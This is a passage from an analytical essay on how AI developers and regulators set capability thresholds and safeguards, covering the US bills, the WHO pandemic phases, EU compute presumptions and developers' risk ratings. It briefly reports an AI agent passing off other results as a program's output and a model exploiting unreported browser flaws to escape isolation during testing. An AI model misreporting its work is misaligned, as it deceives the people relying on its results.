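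| Since April 2026 | Nobody needs to | No effect on the licence or the payments in the announced terms |

OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, since it could then stop sharing revenue and sell access to its models through other cloud companies. Microsoft's interests were mixed. A declaration would reduce its income and end its exclusivity, but it also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. And until a declaration, any model Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI was subject to limits on computing power.

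The panel was a sensible check on a premature declaration, but it could not prevent a late one, because the announced process began only when OpenAI made a declaration. That hardly mattered while OpenAI stood to gain by declaring. With a safeguard trigger, the incentive is usually reversed, since the developer pays for the protections once it admits that its model has reached the threshold. A panel that can act only after the developer comes forward could then wait for years, so someone else has to be able to start the process.

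The panel seems to have had nothing to verify before the companies changed the terms again. In February 2026, they said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and payments from OpenAI until 2030, at the same percentage but with a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. Two large companies with ample legal resources had tried a private definition and then outside judges before choosing fixed dates.

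### Loss limits and embedded evaluators

The pretraining-loss proposal leaves nearly all the roles with the companies. As Kaplan describes it, each company would measure its own loss, decide whether it had reached a common limit, and stop if it had. Companies could check each other, as Pachocki wants, but rivals also have a stake in the result, and they can't repeat a measurement made on another company's private data.

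A third party could take over the measuring with a shared dataset, but it would need access to each company's base models, which few outsiders get. An outside judge is needed even more when a company wants to resume, because that decision depends on how well people can monitor its models. Two testers with the same model and text should get almost the same loss, but they could easily disagree about whether monitoring is good enough. By then, the company also has a finished plan for its next model and strongly wants to proceed.

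Anthropic's plan gives outsiders more to work with. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as:

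- how much of the company's AI research AI does itself
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
- how the company divides its computing power.

Giving evaluators that level of access is a good answer to the objection that only developers know their models, and several organisations are harder to pressure than one. But the plan transfers only some of the roles away from Anthropic. Anthropic proposed these measures itself, and the evaluators' tasks don't include ordering safeguards. If they reported that agents were acting without enough oversight, Anthropic would still decide what to do about it, although publicity might make inaction uncomfortable.

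The arrangement is also voluntary. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argues that the law should require all companies to accept them. The Trump administration has moved in a similar direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If developers choose and pay those auditors, the arrangement will be uncomfortably similar to the ordinary one in Gujarat.

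### Three American bills

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none is law. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare how the proposals divide the work.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
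|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds or standards | Developers set their own risk thresholds (July text), and there are no binding federal safety standards | The new regulator sets up the evaluation system | The government sets safety standards that models must meet |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides on release | The developer, but the government can block a dangerous model | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | The developer, but the Commerce Secretary can block release |

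Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text divides the roles most finely. Large developers write a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, subject to minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The largest developers must also have a licensed private verifier assess the framework and how well it works. Each verifier proposes its own tests, and the Under Secretary grants a licence only if those tests are adequate and the verifier is independent of the AI industry. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which federal and state attorneys general can pursue.

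Developers write the thresholds, which is the weak point. A verifier can criticise a threshold that is set too high, but it starts from the developer's own number. Verifiers may also depend on developers for business. Under the sponsors' June draft, developers would have hired the verifiers themselves, and a firm known for strictness might have found few clients.

The July text does give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protections. It can keep the licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is better than relying on professional pride, though the penalty may come only after a disaster.

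Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release distributed through Targeted News Service. It gives the government the most direct control over model releases, because a developer can't release a model until an official approves it. If officials only had the power to block releases, a model would go out unless someone intervened in time. Under the approval rule, the developer bears the consequences of delay, which probably encourages companies to hand over evidence promptly.

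The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in taking roles away from developers. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

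This draft removes the developer's conflict of interest but puts the standards, the tests and the power to block in one department. A minister under pressure to help American companies, or to punish one of them, could influence all three. Appeals therefore matter more under this draft than under the others. The sponsors promise due process, and companies can generally challenge federal agencies in court.

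The bills differ most on whether private verifiers or officials should run the tests. The June draft's sponsors argued in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the draft, gives a better reason, which is that adequate tests don't exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. Several competing verifiers might try more approaches than one agency would. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, observes that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from nothing.

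There are so few clients that the worry about verifiers competing to please them seems serious, and government testing looks stronger on independence. How quickly the government could test models depends on money and staff that Congress hasn't yet provided. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

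### What happened to the pandemic phases

Public health has a precedent for one body describing a threat and others attaching duties to its description. In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) tracked new strains of influenza on a six-phase scale. Phase 5 meant sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required them in at least one country in another region. The phases described where the virus was spreading but not how ill it made people.

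WHO suggested actions for each phase in its guidance, but it couldn't order governments to take them. Some governments tied their own decisions to the phases anyway. Their national plans called for certain measures at Phase 6, and several countries had signed vaccine contracts that a Phase 6 declaration would activate, such as Britain's with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. WHO defined the phases and decided which one applied, and in those countries its decision also triggered much of the response.

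The contracts made sense because manufacturers need months to produce a vaccine and can't supply everyone at once. A country that waited for its own assessment might have been among the last to get doses.

When the H1N1 virus, or swine flu, spread that spring, the link put WHO under pressure over how it described the outbreak. At its annual assembly in May, several governments, including Britain and Japan, urged it to consider severity before declaring Phase 6. WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases, and called the pandemic moderate. Critics later accused it of exaggerating the threat to help vaccine makers, and Britain and other countries had large stocks of vaccine left over.

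An international committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reviewed WHO's handling of the pandemic and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping secret the names of the experts who advised on the declaration and for not disclosing potential conflicts of interest openly and promptly. The committee also concluded that WHO had lacked a consistent, understandable measure of severity, and that the phases were needlessly complex, with more phases than different responses. It recommended a simpler scale.

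The pandemic is therefore weak evidence for the argument about conflicts of interest. The reviewers found no sign that WHO had distorted its classification for money, although secrecy made that accusation hard to answer. The pandemic is much better evidence for the argument about mandates. WHO could correctly judge that the virus had reached a second region without knowing whether Britain needed two doses of vaccine for every resident. The judgement about doses depended on severity, the country's hospitals and what else the money could buy, and British ministers were accountable for it.

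WHO's 2013 interim guidance, finalised in 2017, replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO still assigns the global phase, but it separates that phase from national decisions and encourages countries to act on their own assessments of risk. A country with an early outbreak can respond before the global phase changes, and one where the outbreak has passed can relax its measures while the global phase is still "pandemic".

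## The argument for separate evidence standards

Whoever classifies an AI model, whether a developer, a private verifier or a government, has to decide what to do when tests don't clearly show whether it has reached a given level. A scale of progress usually leaves such a model at the lower level, while a safeguard policy may treat it as having reached the threshold for safeguards.

### Opposite rules for Larch

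Morris and colleagues let testers deny a system a general level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Safeguard policies often put the burden of proof on those who claim a system falls short of a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen a model's protections unless it had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The reason for acting early is that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

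Suppose testers give Larch, the hypothetical model skilled with dangerous viruses, 1,000 general Level 4 tasks, of which it must pass 900 to meet the standard. They also give it 40 very hard problems about failed virus experiments to find out whether it could help an attacker.

| Test | Passed | Failed | Pass rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | 860 | 140 | 86% | Larch doesn't get Level 4 |
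| Virus problems | 9 | 31 | 22.5% | Larch gets biological safeguards |

A pass rate of 22.5% is enough for the safeguards, although 86% isn't enough for the level. Such a low rate can be enough for the safeguards because specialists also fail most problems of this kind. Experts averaged 22% on a virology test used in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Unfinished testing also affects progress ratings and safeguards in opposite ways. If the testers had to stop after 800 general tasks, Larch couldn't have passed 900, so it wouldn't get Level 4. If they had to stop after five virus problems, they couldn't rule out dangerous help even if Larch had failed all five, because a model that solves 22.5% of such problems would fail five in a row about 28% of the time.

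A model's failure at an essential step of an attack can also count against triggering a safeguard, but only if attackers can't get past that step another way and the failure persists when testers try hard to draw out the ability. Larch's trouble with complicated diagrams counts against its general level whether or not an attacker would ever need a diagram.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether the model had reached that threshold.

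Anthropic had specific reasons for concern about Claude Opus 4. The model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring a virus. Outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, improved more modestly and didn't approach the threshold.

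Before it finished these assessments, Anthropic had also decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready early and start improving them. They included programs that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, along with more than 100 security controls. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

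In the same report, Anthropic ruled out any need for the stricter ASL-4 protections. It therefore made a finding about ASL-4 but only a provisional decision about ASL-3. The label "ASL-3" alone doesn't show this difference.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The test results were mixed, and the card says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

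| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments | No better than earlier models | Above the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs |
| Questions on unwritten practical knowledge | Better than most experts with PhDs | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
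| 10 very hard questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 correct | An earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5 |
| Designing proteins with a specialised program | Couldn't run it, and passed off other results as the program's | o3 had failed in a similar way |

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, ran the last two tests. OpenAI also had seven experts work with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, and thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgement. The experts found mistakes that could set even someone with some experience back by months.

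OpenAI based its decision mainly on an accumulation of small improvements. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and several steps that each looked minor could together carry a model across. This is a good reason for precaution, because a developer who only compares each model with the last might never see a step large enough to act on. But it isn't enough to describe this model as having crossed the threshold, because it only supports the view that some model in the series will.

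The evidence therefore justified treating the model as High without establishing that it had the capabilities that define High. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5.

### How developers worded their decisions in 2026

Anthropic now calls its two main thresholds in this area CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, without saying whether the model actually had them.

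The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, is less consistent. Anthropic judges in the summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". But in the body, the company finds it hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold, and says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it.

The tests behind this judgement leave room for doubt. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 58% on the virology test where experts averaged 22%. It was much less reliable at designing DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic concluded from all these tests that the model may cross CB-1. The evidence in the body of the card fits that "may" better than the "has" in the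 summary.

Anthropic decided that the model did not cross CB-2, because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was overconfident about technical details and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Testers would deny a general level in much the same way, by listing things that skilled people can do and the model can't. Some evidence pointed the other way. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists used the model to develop a plan, and the best team of non-specialists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

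The decision about CB-2 could have been risky if the safeguards had depended on it alone. But Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology with both good and harmful uses, as it had for Mythos 5, an earlier model for which it had found the CB-2 judgement much less clear. The company thus required stronger evidence to claim that a model had crossed CB-2 than to restrict it.

gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement push such decisions towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would favour caution. A warning level would help if testers could recognise it more easily than CB-2 itself. They would still need a rule for unclear results near the warning level.

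### Astra's two dates

OpenAI was clearer about the Critical cybersecurity threshold because it made two separate statements about the same model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold.

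Staff gathered much stronger evidence in those 25 days. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. So staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts directed it at a well-protected browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer.

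OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model came out, could therefore say plainly that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also records that the company strengthened its safeguards earlier, when it had determined only that Astra might reach that level. Readers can find out when the precaution began and when OpenAI had evidence that Astra met the threshold.

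The question about biological weapons has stayed open much longer. Anthropic still lacked full confidence about CB-1 in September 2026, sixteen months after it released Opus 4 with protections against a similar danger. This is partly because testers can watch a browser attack succeed on an isolated computer, but they can't ask a novice to make a weapon, so they must rely on substitute tests. Separate evidence standards therefore matter most for dangers that nobody can safely test from start to finish.

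By November, OpenAI was rating its newest models in several areas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra High in AI self-improvement. The ratings don't show how good the evidence is in each area. OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity followed a demonstration, while its first High rating in biology was a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps readers who look beyond the rating by separating the tests for High biological capabilities from those for Critical.

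### Why one label can't report both

These cases support using separate evidence standards for describing AI progress and triggering safeguards. People use descriptions of progress to learn what systems can do, so whoever publishes them should assign a model a level only once evidence shows that the model has reached it. But a developer may need to add safeguards before anyone has that evidence. In uncertain cases, using a single label for both purposes will either credit a model with an ability that nobody has shown or delay safeguards that are already needed.

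Descriptions can rest on best estimates instead of proof, but best estimates also conflict with precaution. Scientists often publish best estimates, and a public body could report that a model has probably reached Level 4. But if a model has a 20% chance of being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, the best estimate is that it can't, while the developer may still have good reason to apply safeguards.

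A compromise standard would serve both purposes badly. Suppose a developer reports an ability and adds safeguards once a model is more likely than not to have it. A model with a 40% chance of being able to provide serious help with a weapon would get no additional safeguards. If the chance were 60%, the developer would publicly report the ability despite a 40% chance that the report is wrong.

The argument does not apply when the evidence is decisive. After 1 September, the same evidence justified both calling Astra Critical and protecting it accordingly. A supporter of a single label could hope that better tests will make uncertain cases rare. That may happen in cybersecurity, but it looks unlikely for biological weapons.

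### One scale with probabilities

A better reply is that a scale could give each model a probability for every level instead of placing it at one. The people who describe progress and those who order safeguards could then apply different rules to the same probabilities.

A scale could measure only biological skill, so that the description and the safeguard concern the same ability. A model at Bio 1 can repeat textbook material, one at Bio 2 can help a trained biologist, and one at Bio 3 can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Testers give a hypothetical new model, Rowan, a 25% chance of being at Bio 1, 60% at Bio 2 and 15% at Bio 3. The public register lists the most likely level, which is Bio 2. The safeguards for Bio 3 apply whenever the chance of Bio 3 is at least 10%, so they apply to Rowan.

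Rowan is therefore listed as Bio 2 but has the Bio 3 safeguards. The listing and the safeguards are consistent because the register records what is most likely, while the safeguards protect against something less likely but much worse.

The testers then run one more experiment. They expect a model at Bio 1 to pass it 5% of the time, one at Bio 2 30% of the time and one at Bio 3 90% of the time. Rowan's overall chance of passing is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.90, or about 33%. A pass would raise the chance that Rowan is at Bio 3 from 15% to 41% (0.135 / 0.3275), and a failure would lower it to 2%.

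| Evidence | Bio 1 | Bio 2 | Bio 3 | Published level | Bio 3 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 25% | 60% | 15% | Bio 2 | On |
| Rowan passes | 4% | 55% | 41% | Bio 2 | On |
| Rowan fails | 35% | 62% | 2% | Bio 2 | Off |

The published level is the same in every row, but the experiment determines whether Rowan needs the safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell from the level alone whether the safeguards are on. Knowing only that they are on also isn't enough to tell whether the chance of Bio 3 is 15% or 41%.

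This reply is right that describing progress and triggering safeguards don't need different scales, since both can use the same measure, levels and even probabilities. But it works only because the two rules require different amounts of evidence, which is what the argument for separate evidence standards claims. It also means giving up a single classification for both purposes.

The descriptive rule also needs care because "most likely" is a weaker standard than "shown". If the chances were 30%, 34% and 36% for Bio 1, Bio 2 and Bio 3, the register would list Rowan as Bio 3 even though it was probably lower. A stricter register could report the highest level that a model has at least a 90% chance of having reached. Before the experiment, that would be Bio 1, because Rowan has only a 75% chance of being at Bio 2 or above. If Rowan passed, that chance would rise to 96% and the register would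 list it as Bio 2.

Estimating the probabilities honestly is harder than applying the rules. Developers have no long record of similar models and attacks from which to calculate them, and OpenAI says its tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do. Two careful experts could easily put Rowan's chance of Bio 3 at 8% and 15%, on opposite sides of the trigger. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a reason to prefer the expert who chose 8%.

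Even a rough probability would be clearer than "cannot rule out", which could mean 2% or 40%. Neither Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 nor OpenAI's August post about Astra gave one. Taken literally, the phrase has no lower limit, because no set of tests can completely rule out an ability. As models get better at the substitute tests, developers could become unable to rule out the danger for any of them, and the trigger would no longer distinguish between models. In practice, both companies pointed to specific signs of danger, which is a better standard than the phrase suggests.

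Anthropic has partly moved away from yes-or-no decisions. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in one of its earlier 2026 system cards, reports that the policy the company adopted in February puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. But a judgement that risk is "low" still needs an evidence standard, and is harder for readers to check than a stated probability.

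### What happens when readers take a precaution as proof

If 20 models had the same probabilities as Rowan did before the extra experiment, all 20 would have the Bio 3 safeguards, but on average only three would be at Bio 3. Anyone who counted the models with safeguards to find out how many could guide a novice would get nearly seven times the right number.

Journalists made a similar mistake about ChatGPT agent. Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), in Fortune, states that the High rating means the model can give novices meaningful help and enable them to create known threats. Further down, it reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. The text of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is more careful than its headline, reporting only that the model "might" raise the risk.

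OpenAI made the misunderstanding easier. Boaz Barak, a member of its staff, wrote that the risk was "very real" and also that he couldn't say for sure whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. The two statements are compatible, because an uncertain danger is still a risk, but the first is more likely to make headlines. The company also called the threshold "High capability", which sounds like a finding about the model.

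Even close readers can confuse a model reaching ASL-3 with Anthropic treating it as if it had, as a commenter did on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Others understood the distinction well. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence of risk. Clear wording evidently reaches specialists, but most other people see only a short label.

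These misreadings can distort the history of AI progress. A chart of OpenAI's ratings would show biological capability jumping to High in July 2025. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the system card, found that the model performed much like o3 and other past models. Some of its abilities were new, such as finding obscure publications, but much of the apparent jump came from OpenAI's decision to assign the rating without waiting for proof. A chart of Anthropic's protections would have the same problem, since the company had planned to strengthen them for its next top model anyway.

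The strength of a safeguard is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. That decision reflects how hard it is to tell the two apart, as well as how worried the company was. It doesn't show that most of the blocked answers could have helped someone build a weapon.

A precaution can also reduce the effort that goes into finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the September system card, Anthropic explains that it may spend less time discussing this question when it already has the necessary protections in place. This is sensible, because staff could be working on the next danger instead. But the public then has to rely on a provisional classification for longer, and researchers who want to know when models acquired the ability may never get an answer.

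Outside testing can supply some of the missing information. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological skill from earlier models, with no distinct step up. It also found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The biological rating stayed at High, so it reflected neither result.

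Misreading also makes it harder to remove a precaution. If later tests had shown that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, Anthropic could have returned it to the ordinary protections, as it said it might. Readers who took ASL-3 as proof of danger would have thought the company was weakening the protections on a model that could help build weapons. A developer that expects alarming headlines whenever it acts early also has a reason to wait for definitive evidence, and someone may misuse the model before that evidence arrives.

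## One measure with separate decisions

Developers have less reason to delay if crossing a line only obliges someone to look more closely. Screening measures, such as a benchmark score or the computing power used in training, work this way, and the decision on safeguards depends on what the closer look finds. By the validity argument, the measure then has to support only the conclusion that a closer look is worth the effort.

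### Who does what

A complete screening procedure has six steps:

1. A regulator, or the developer in a voluntary scheme, chooses the general measure and the cut point.
2. The developer measures each new model, starting during training, and reports any model that crosses the line.
3. Testers who understand the hazards assess that model within a fixed time, while the developer restricts its use.
4. Someone with authority over releases decides which safeguards the model needs.
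5. The developer can contest the result, and the regulator can order an assessment of a model below the line.
6. The regulator looks for dangerous models that the screen missed and adjusts the measure or the cut point.

A developer whose model crosses the line faces a few weeks of testing instead of a lasting restriction, so it has less to gain from manipulating the measure than it would under a limit on pretraining loss. It still has some reason to manipulate the measure, because a model that is never closely assessed probably won't get the safeguards either.

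### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which includes any with "high-impact capabilities". According to *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, suitable tests and benchmarks should establish whether a model has these capabilities, but the law presumes it does if training took more than 10^25 operations. That figure was still in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, although the Commission can change it as training methods and chips improve.

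The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance, according to a recital published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This is an advantage over benchmark scores, which are available later.

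In its notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

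Besides screening models, the presumption triggers duties. Developers of classified models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Many of the specific safeguards depend on what the assessment finds, but the reporting and security duties come with classification. The Commission must also publish a list of classified models. A model can be on the list because of computing power alone, so being listed does not prove that it is dangerous.

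### Anthropic's effective computing power

Anthropic tried to account for better training methods as well as the number of operations by using effective computing power, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines by performance. Suppose a new model uses twice as many operations as the last one, and better methods make each operation as effective as two operations were before. The model should perform as if its developer had used four times as many operations with the old methods, so its effective computing power is four times as high.

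Anthropic compared each new model with the last one to have had a full assessment. It conducted another assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It set a time interval for those improvements because it had no precise way to measure them. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic missed that deadline by three days in 2024 and decided that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

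Staff then had about a month to identify the most likely attacks, test the model without its safety training and forecast how much it might still improve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the staff's report and decided whether the ordinary protections were enough. If they decided to release the model, they told the board first.

Anthropic planned to calculate effective computing power on data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science, which would have tied the screen more closely to the hazards than most general scores are. But it called the method an open research question. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post criticising the 2024 revision, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. It said a firm commitment to an assessment at least every six months would be better.

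The fourfold trigger no longer applies. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The main text gives no number for this, so outsiders have less to check than before. Anthropic must also report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months, which partly makes up for this.

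A comparison of general capability still informs decisions about safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system card* (2026) reports that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable one, but that staff still tested it separately for misalignment, automated research and help with weapons.

### Microsoft's early indicator

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (current edition February 2026) comes closest to the full procedure, although Microsoft itself fills most of the roles. The framework covers models subject to laws on advanced AI, including the EU's, so the European count of operations can determine which models Microsoft screens.

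Staff run benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous planning with tools, and software engineering. They run them during and after pretraining, after later training, and before release, then at least every six months. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes can't be used to compare them.

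A model with "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating means more review and stronger protections. Executive officers make the final decision on release after weighing the benefits against the remaining risk.

Microsoft doesn't publish the score that counts as frontier capability, so it's hard to tell whether a given model should have gone on to the deeper assessment. The company considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator for now, but it intends to screen with more direct tests of the dangers as those tests mature. The screen would then probably miss less, but it would no longer use the same measure as descriptions of general progress.

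### The capability index in the Mythos assessment

In April 2026, Anthropic used a general measure to look for a different danger when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. It wanted to know whether AI had begun to double the pace of AI progress. It could no longer rule this out with its automated research tasks because recent models did too well on them, so it adapted Epoch AI's capability index, adding many of its own private benchmarks.

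The index uses item response theory, which also lets educational testers compare people who sat different exams. As well as an ability for each model, it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, and puts both on one scale. In a common version, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points below it should score 12%. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Models don't all need to take the same benchmarks, as long as the sets they take overlap enough to link them.

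Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. If *a* is 0.1, a model 50 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3%, and a model 60 points above it should score 99.8%. A few badly written questions could hide a difference that small, so Mythos Preview's place on the scale was quite uncertain.

Anthropic staff plotted the scores of the company's leading models against time. They fitted one straight line up to a chosen model, the break point, and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean capabilities were improving twice as fast as before. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, lists the results for the three break points Anthropic tried.

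| Model where the line bends | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

All three ratios show acceleration, but the largest depends almost entirely on the gap between two models released about two months apart. That gap is roughly 11 points, a rate of 67.4 points a year, and would have taken more than eight months at the old rate. If Mythos Preview's score were 5 points too high, the ratio would fall from 4.3 to about 2.4. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures asked whether the jump started a faster trend, but one model wasn't enough to tell.

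### From a steeper line to faster research

Anthropic used the index as a screen. It reasoned that AI couldn't be driving an acceleration if overall progress hadn't sped up. Staff would have to find the cause of any speedup.

This reasoning isn't airtight. If progress would otherwise have halved because good ideas were running out, AI that doubled it would leave the line straight. In this case the line did bend, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace:

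- Interviews with the people involved traced the gains to human research done without much help from AI.
- The line reflects how Mythos Preview was built, so it says nothing about what Mythos Preview would contribute to later models.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
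- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when staff looked into them.

The company concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't reached the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was staff's daily experience with the model, not the index. The model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Outside testers found something similar. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

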